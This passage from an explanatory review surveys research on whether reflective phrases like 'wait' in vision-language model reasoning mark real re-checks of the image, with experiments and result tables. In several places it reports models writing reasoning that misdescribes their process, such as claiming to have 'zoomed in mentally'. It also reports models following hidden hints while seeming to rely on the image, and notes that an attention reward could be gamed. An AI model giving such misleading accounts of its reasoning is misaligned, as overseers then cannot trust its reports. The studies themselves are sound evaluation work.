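The researchers built these examples differently. A language model worked on each problem, querying a separate VLM for the visual information it needed, and then tried to answer. If the answer was wrong, it queried the VLM for more. The researchers dropped examples that succeeded after one round and used a language model to join the rest into continuous text. In the resulting examples, the reasoning returns to the image several times.

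After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples, they applied GRPO with an extra reward for correct answers:

$$r_v = \frac{\text{attention to the image in the second half of the answer}}{\text{attention to the image in the first half}}$$

They multiplied this ratio by 0.5 and added it to the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer. If attention falls by 50% from the first half to the second, the bonus is 0.25. A model could also raise the ratio by attending less to the image in the first half, which would defeat the purpose.

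They called the trained model Reflection-V. The table shows average accuracy on MathVision, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro and M3CoT, a benchmark of general reasoning with images:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0 |
| GRPO | 51.9 |
| GRPO with the attention reward | 52.6 |
| Cold start, then GRPO | 55.2 |
| Cold start, then GRPO with the attention reward (Reflection-V) | 56.4 |

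The attention reward added about 1 point and the cold start more than 3. The cold-start examples came from larger models, so they might have helped for reasons unrelated to looking at the image again. Jian and colleagues tested this by replacing the examples with reasoning based on captions of images from the same source data. The average score fell to 52.2, no better than without a cold start.

This is good evidence that the new examples taught something useful that captions did not. They may have taught the model to return to the image, but they also contained more visual detail and excluded problems that a single round could solve.

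Reflection-V also scored 53.9% on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination, compared with 49.5% for the original model and 42.3% for OpenVLThinker. So training a VLM to reason doesn't have to make it hallucinate more.

As answers grew longer, Reflection-V's attention to the image and dependence on the image fell more slowly than OpenVLThinker's. In one example, Reflection-V's attention to the image rose sharply when it wrote "Let's check the image again", and it then found information it had missed. So the phrase can coincide with renewed use of the image, but one selected example can't show how often it does.

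Gong and colleagues trained on the other measure of reliance, giving the model a bonus when its predictions change more without the image. The bonus applies only at the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain what to write next. These often include "examine" and "reconsider", but also words such as "based" and "draw". With Qwen3-VL-2B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 43.0%, compared with 40.8% for GRPO. Removing the bonus but still training only on the uncertain tokens gave 41.5%.

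Doubling the bonus lowered the average score on the four reasoning benchmarks from 40.1% to 37.7%, and multiplying the bonus by ten caused training to collapse. A model can evidently become more sensitive to an image without getting better at answering questions about it.

### What happens after "wait"

*OPD-Aha* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that reflection and renewed use of the image can occur together. It uses distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions, so it doesn't show reinforcement learning producing reflection.

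The student is Qwen3.5 with 4 or 9 billion parameters, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model. The student answers from the full image, while the teacher sees a crop of the relevant region. At each step, the teacher predicts the next token from the student's text so far.

This arrangement can fail when the student misreads the image early on, because its mistaken explanation gradually shifts the teacher toward the same error. By about the middle of a failed answer, the teacher favored the student's wrong answer, even though the teacher had a better view of the image.

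Qiu and colleagues found that the crop still pushed the teacher towards the right answer. They showed this by running the teacher again with a plain patch of the crop's average color in place of the crop. The student then learns from a target that exaggerates the difference:

$$q(v) \propto p_{\text{crop}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{crop}}(v)}{p_{\text{blank}}(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, which was 4 in the main results. Suppose the teacher gives the next word of a mistaken explanation a probability of 60% with the crop and 80% with the blank, and gives "wait" 2% in both cases. With the crop, the mistaken word is 30 times as likely as "wait", but in the new target it is only about 9.5 times as likely. The method never rewards "wait" directly, but it makes "wait" relatively more likely where the image contradicts the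 text.

The students did learn to write "wait" and "actually" more often. On six benchmarks of fine visual detail, accuracy improved at both sizes:

| Training | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| GRPO | 72.7 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary distillation from the crop | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| OPD-Aha | 80.4 | 81.4 |

The method also improved the 4B model's scores on visual mathematics, for which it had no special training. MathVista rose from 78.4% to 80.0% and MathVerse from 73.6% to 75.7%. Early in training, answers grew longer for a time while accuracy on the training questions fell, so length did not track improvement in this run. Accuracy recovered later.

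Qiu and colleagues lined up answers at their first reflective word and compared them with similar positions in answers without one. After the word, the student's earlier text had less influence on its predictions, and the image's influence rose after a short delay.

This pattern appears across many answers and is what we'd expect if the model were looking again, but it is only a correlation. The researchers did not insert or remove "wait", so the word may help make the model use the image again, or it may only mark a point where the image was already outweighing the text. They also compared OPD-Aha with ordinary distillation after the same reflective passages. OPD-Aha's advantage in favoring the right answer was largest within the first eight tokens, while its advantage in using the image was larger later, so the later rise in visual influence can't fully explain the preference for the right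 answer.

The examples show how hard it is to interpret the model's text. In one, the student model correctly reads a poster as "ELY DIOCESE", then writes that the spelling might be "Diocess". It writes "Wait", goes over the word again and returns to its original reading. This corrected a mistake, but one the model had introduced after reading the word correctly. The model also writes that it "zoomed in mentally", although it received no enlarged image.

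Gong and colleagues come closer to a causal test. They blocked access to the image at one of the uncertain tokens, restored it immediately and let the model finish its answer. For comparison, they did the same at a matched position elsewhere. On MathVerse problems with all the information in the picture, accuracy fell from 24.0% to 20.8% when they blocked the image at the matched position and to 18.6% when they blocked it at an uncertain token, an extra loss of 2.2 points. On problems with most of the information in the text, blocking the image at an uncertain token caused no extra loss.

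The contrast between the two kinds of problem fits the idea that the image matters more at these points. But the effect is small and comes from only 100 problems of each kind, and many of the uncertain tokens have nothing to do with checking the image. A direct test would block the image throughout the passage after "let me check the image" and compare the result with blocking it during an equally long passage elsewhere.

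### When looking again is an action

Some systems give the model new visual input when it checks the image again, which makes the check observable. For example, the model may request a crop, which the system enlarges and encodes as new visual tokens. This can reveal detail that the first encoding lost, and the request records which region was encoded again.

Jin and colleagues report that when part of an image was covered by a mosaic, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on it, found too little detail and declined to answer. The models without such tools seldom declined in the same kind of test, though this is only one example from o3.

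Other methods reinsert the original visual tokens during the answer. This adds no detail, but it puts the image closer to the text the model is writing and partly offsets the dilution of attention. TVC, one such model, averaged 29.9% on the six benchmarks Gong and colleagues used, compared with 33.5% for plain GRPO from the same starting model. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the image.

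Cropping doesn't guarantee a better result either. Qiu and colleagues report that four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that can manipulate images averaged between 66.7% and 72.1% on the benchmarks of fine visual detail. Qwen3.5-9B scored 74.0% without manipulating images. The models differ in many ways besides tool use, but the scores show that a VLM can read fine detail well from a single encoding.

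A model also has to call the tool. When Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to reason with tools, it tended to use ones that work on text, such as calculators, over those that could have helped it examine the image.

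## What can length and reflection tell us about what a model has learned?

When a model writes "let me check", the phrase is the only record of a check, whereas a system that crops an image also records which region it encoded again. We can learn about a model's abilities from such phrases only if we know how they affect its answers. Finding out takes experiments in which researchers plant an error, remove some text or force the model to reconsider.

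### Three readings of "Wait, let me check"

Suppose a VLM is finding the third angle of the earlier triangle, with angles of 40° and 75°, and writes "Wait, let me check" partway through. The phrase could be:

- an empty phrase, which has no effect on the answer
- a habit of reconsidering, which sometimes changes the answer, but about as readily when it was right as when it was wrong
- a working check, which tends to change wrong answers and leave right ones alone.

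Each reading predicts different results:

| Test | Empty phrase | Habit | Working check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant an error, such as 50° in place of 40° | The error carries through to the answer | The answer sometimes changes, but the phrase is no more common than usual | The phrase becomes more common and the answer usually returns to 65° |
| Delete the phrase and the passage it introduces | Accuracy stays the same | Some answers change, in both directions | More errors survive |
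| Start from a right answer | It stays right | It sometimes becomes wrong | It nearly always stays right |

Different interpretations can apply to the same model on different tasks. For example, it might actually check its work in arithmetic but only write phrases that sound like checking when it reasons about images.

A habit can also raise accuracy, so it is easy to mistake for a check. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had a 1.5-billion-parameter text model answer each question, then asked it again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" added. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong, which looks like error detection.

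But the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong, as we would expect if the model revised its answers out of habit. On cryptic crosswords, it made about 62% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 7% of the wrong ones, and accuracy barely changed. Some wrong answers must also have changed to other wrong answers, so the prompt may have led the model to change wrong answers more often than these figures suggest.

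Reflective phrases such as "Wait" may also help a reader find the doubtful parts of an answer, even if the model doesn't resolve the doubt. Yang and colleagues examined text models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Sentences such as "Is that possible?" tended to have a lower probability than sentences that restated the problem, so they marked places where the model was less certain. The models' uncertainty rose with difficulty on the number game Countdown but fell on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers.

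### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a text model's reasoning affects its final answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, cut the reasoning off there, added "The final result is" and read the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is

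$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p_{11}-p_{10}|+|p_{01}-p_{00}|\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original answer. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they contain changed numbers, and the second gives the same information for the step itself. Suppose changing the step lowers the probability from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 10% when they aren't. The score is then half of 0.01 + 0.20, or 0.105.

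Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, these made up nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification.

A step with a low score may still have a purpose. If the model is already almost certain of the right answer, a good check will confirm it and change nothing. The half of the score with altered earlier steps is more revealing, because a working check should then bring the model back to the right answer. In one example, the model writes a correct verification, but its final answer still follows the earlier error. In cases like this, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations during the verification to give that step more influence. At best, this recovered the right answer about 51%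 of the time. So the written check was often good enough to fix the error, but the model hadn't used it.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. After fine-tuning on 300 examples shortened this way, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still scored 88% on MATH, with 488 tokens per answer instead of 732. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but its figures show a one-third reduction. The method is approximate, focuses on mathematics, and doesn't test whether a VLM uses an image.

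Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two medical VLMs in *Position, Not Provenance*. They took a model's reasoning about a scan and changed one detail that should change the answer, such as "left" to "right". When they presented the edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit 33.3% of the time and MedGemma's 55.9%. When they inserted it as the model's own reasoning, the figures rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing any clinical fact altered fewer than 3% of answers.

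So the written reasoning did affect these models' answers. But when an edit contradicts the scan and the answer follows the edit, the model has failed to catch an error, which is evidence that it doesn't reliably check its reasoning against the scan. Some edits may have corrected a mistake by accident, because the original reasoning wasn't always right. Both models followed the edited text more often when a plain gray image replaced the scan, which suggests that the real scan helped them avoid following some of the edits.

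In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They cut each answer off at successive points and recorded which option the model favored. Most models settled on an option before they began reasoning or within the first few steps, and the rest of the reasoning usually strengthened that choice, whether it was right or wrong.

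They also calculated a net gain, which is the share of initially wrong answers that reasoning corrected minus the share of initially right answers that it overturned. If reasoning corrects 20 of 40 wrong answers and overturns 6 of 60 right ones, the net gain is 50% − 10%, or 40 percentage points. The net gain would be about zero for the forced second pass on MATH-500, even though accuracy rose.

Reasoning-trained models had larger net gains than instruct models on MathVerse, and their accuracy rose steadily as they used more of their own reasoning. This is good evidence that later steps improve these VLMs' answers. For the Qwen3-VL reasoning models, though, the net gain was largest when the problem was mostly in the text and smallest when all of it was in the image. Net gain also measures the effect of all the reasoning together, so it doesn't show what reflection contributed.

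The text can also give a false impression of where an answer came from. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added a misleading hint to the prompt, the models often followed it even though the image contained enough information to answer correctly. Reasoning models mentioned the hint more often than instruct models, but their long, fluent answers could still seem to rely on the image when they were following the hint.

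Two other studies suggest that the visual parts of VLMs' reasoning are often the least connected to the answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examines models that learned through reinforcement learning to mix visual material into their written reasoning. Altering the visual material hardly changed their predictions, while altering the text changed them significantly. The paper attributes this to rewarding models for including visual material regardless of whether it is correct. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) found that VLMs can reach right answers through steps that misdescribe the image. Its method, which finds such steps and has the model rewrite them, reduced the misdescriptions and preserved accuracy, so a better account of the image didn't necessarily produce better answers.

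### Planting errors about the image

The most direct test of visual reflection is to plant a false description of the image and see whether the model corrects it. *MIRA* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes this in both its training and its evaluation.

Yin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe an image, then used GPT-5.4 to introduce an error that would affect the answer. They kept the example only if another model, without seeing the image, answered correctly from the original description and wrongly from the altered one. The altered description became the beginning of the VLM's answer. During GRPO training, they added a phrase such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image" after the description in half of the answers in each group. A correct answer received a bonus if the model had also rejected the planted error and stated what the image showed.

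They then tested the model without these added phrases. A judge model that could see the image looked for explicit reflection, and a bare "let me check" didn't count:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with reflection, error planted | 27.4% | 43.0% |
| Accuracy of reflective answers, with or without a planted error | 36.3% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy, error planted | 19.5% | 50.7% |
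| Accuracy, no error planted | 43.5% | 68.7% |

The trained model resisted planted errors much better, but explicit reflection can't explain all of the improvement. Its accuracy on these questions was higher than its rate of reflection, so at least 7.7% of its answers were correct without explicit reflection. Accuracy also rose by 25 points on questions without a planted error, so much of the improvement probably came from better general problem-solving.

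Yin and colleagues isolated the effect of the phrase by adding it to the trained model's context on 500 more examples with planted errors. The share of answers containing reflection rose from 42.2% to an average of 90.4%, and accuracy rose from 42.2% to 54.7%. The weights and questions were the same, so this is strong evidence that the phrase can help a VLM recover from an error. If the phrase worked only by causing reflection, about one in four of the extra reflections produced an extra right answer.

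The wording of the seven phrases made little difference to accuracy, even though some referred to the image and others were only questions about whether the previous output was correct. But every example contained an error. Without the same test on correct answers, we can't tell whether the model was checking its output or responding out of habit.

The results on ordinary benchmarks, with no planted errors or added phrases, are less clear:

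| Benchmark and training | Accuracy | Answers with reflection | Accuracy of reflective answers | False corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, GRPO | 72.9% | 4.1% | 85.4% | 3 of 1,000 |
| MathVista, MIRA | 75.2% | 5.4% | 66.7% | 2 of 1,000 |
| MathVerse, GRPO | 51.5% | 8.9% | 57.8% | 12 of 3,940 |
| MathVerse, MIRA | 53.8% | 15.8% | 69.8% | 42 of 3,940 |

On MathVista, these percentages correspond to 35 right answers out of 41 reflective answers with GRPO, and 36 out of 54 with MIRA. MIRA had 23 more right answers in total, but only one more among reflective answers. Training with planted errors may have made the model more accurate, but it didn't do so mainly through visible self-correction on this benchmark.

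On MathVerse, correct reflective answers rose by about 230, while total correct answers rose by only about 90, so the GRPO model had probably answered many of the same questions correctly without reflecting. Yin and colleagues warn that the accuracy of reflective answers doesn't identify a causal effect, because the models may reflect on different questions. False corrections also rose, from about 3% of reflective answers to nearly 7%.

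They describe two ways reflection failed. Sometimes the model corrected its description of the image but kept reasoning from the old one. On questions without a planted error, its descriptions of the image before and after reflecting were sometimes inconsistent with each other.

### From noticing a conflict to fixing it

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models make on their own. It tested eleven multimodal models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures and the arrangement of letters. Solvers often have to abandon their first interpretation of these puzzles.

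In one puzzle, the letters M and A appear inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first suggested "man-in-the-moon". It then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully", read the picture as "M-A-in-E" and reached the correct answer, "Maine". The next passage began "Let us reconsider" but repeated the same solution, so one response contained both a useful revision and a phrase of reflection that changed nothing.

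Guo and colleagues tracked each model's candidate answers, the clues it had used and how well the two fitted together. They counted a revision as substantive only if it changed at least one of these, had an identifiable trigger and rested on evidence from the puzzle. They then measured how far each revision got:

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible revisions that were substantive | 14.7% (Kimi K2.6) | 67.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
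| Substantive revisions that found something better | 47.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 73.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Better interpretations that the model kept | 39.8% (Doubao 2.1 Pro) | 92.3% (GPT-5.5) |
| Answers with a detected conflict that led to an effective revision | 33.1% (MiniMax M3) | 67.3% (Qwen 3.8 Max) |

A model can identify a problem without fixing it, or produce a better interpretation and then drop it. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped a better interpretation 653 times out of 1,084.

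Some models' revisions did look like working checks. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 answers that were wrong at first and changed only 6 of 101 right answers to wrong ones. The correction rate was about the same as in the forced second pass on MATH-500, but right answers became wrong about a quarter as often. MiniMax M3 corrected 9 of 230 wrong answers and changed 3 of 27 right answers to wrong ones. These counts include only puzzles for which the answer named an early favorite, and 27 right answers are too few for a reliable rate.

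Guo and colleagues also tested whether earlier reasoning makes it harder for a model to revise an answer. They stopped two Qwen models just after each had identified a conflict. The models then continued either with their earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a short statement of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer 56.7% of the time with its earlier reasoning and 25.0% without it. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the rates were 47.7% and 9.1%.

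But most of the new answers were wrong too. The share of wrong answers that became right rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Qwen 3.8 Max, and chance could explain both increases. Both models also changed more right answers to wrong ones. Earlier text can therefore keep a model repeating a mistake, but removing it usually doesn't lead to the right answer. Adding written facts about what the picture showed helped more, raising accuracy by 10 to 16 points in three models, which suggests that many failures began with perception.

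Language models labelled most of these revisions, and two of them agreed only moderately on individual events (an F1 score of 76.7%, where 100% is perfect agreement). The results also don't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because Guo and colleagues didn't compare models before and after it.

### Reading an imagined training run

Suppose a team trains a 7B instruct VLM on geometry problems with GRPO. Its average answer doubles from 300 tokens to 600. Reflective words triple from 0.3 to 0.9 per answer, but rise only from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on 1,000 test questions rises from 44% to 50%.

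**Untrained baseline.** The team gives the original model the same prompt, length cap and temperature. If it reflects in a few percent of its answers, training amplified the behaviour. If it never reflects in tens of thousands of answers, training may have created the behaviour, though this wouldn't show that reflecting is useful. The team should also ask the original model for direct answers. If it scores 49% that way, five of the six points only recover accuracy that the model lost by writing out its reasoning.

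The team repeats the run with several random seeds. If accuracy rises by about six points every time, but answers get longer in only one run out of three, the gain doesn't depend on longer answers. If the gains are 6, 1 and −1 points, the original result may have been luck. If length and accuracy rise in every run, the training reliably produces both, but one still may not cause the other.

Suppose a model's accuracy rises six points after training, from 44% to 50%. The checking program couldn't read 10% of the original model's answers and 2% of the trained model's, and it marked those answers wrong. Among readable answers, accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.0%, so about two-thirds of the gain could come from learning the format. If the gain is still six points after someone grades the unreadable answers by hand, learning the format doesn't explain it.

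**Matched difficulty.** The team samples many answers to each question and compares the reflective ones with the rest. This can change the result considerably. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained, mathematics answers that changed approach were 18.4 points less accurate than the rest, but adjusting for the problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. If the imagined model's reflective answers are more accurate than its other answers to the same question, reflection may be helping. If they are less accurate, reflection may be harmful, or it may simply follow early mistakes.

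To test whether a trained model needs reflection, a team can stop each answer just before its first reflective passage, block such passages and let the model finish. As a control, the team interrupts the answers at the same points without blocking anything. If accuracy is 50% in both cases, the model doesn't need reflection when it answers, although reflection may have helped it learn during training. If accuracy falls to 47% only with blocking, reflection adds about three points to the trained model's accuracy. The team should also run the test on the original model, because if reflection already added one point before training, it explains only about two points of the accuracy gain from training.

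This still doesn't show whether reflection is a habit or a working check, so the team also plants errors. If the model corrects 40% of them with reflection and 15% without it, and reflection changes only 2% of right answers to wrong ones, the model has a working check for errors of that kind. If reflection makes right answers wrong as often as it corrects wrong ones, the model has learned only to try again.

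Researchers can test whether reflection uses the image by hiding it during reflective passages, then during equally long passages elsewhere. If neither affects accuracy, the reflection works from text alone. It may still catch mistakes in algebra, but "let me look at the figure again" would misdescribe what the model does. If hiding the image lowers accuracy only during reflective passages, they probably contain real visual checks. If it lowers accuracy equally in both places, the model uses the image throughout, and the reflective words don't mark any special use of it.

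Finally, the team tests the model on new tasks involving charts, photographs and science diagrams. If accuracy improves there, and deleting the reflection or hiding the image during it removes the improvement, the model has probably learned a visual check that works beyond geometry. If accuracy improves but the answers are short and contain little reflection, the model has learned something useful that doesn't depend on writing long, reflective answers. If the answers contain more reflective words but are no more accurate, training has changed how the model writes without making it better at solving these tasks.
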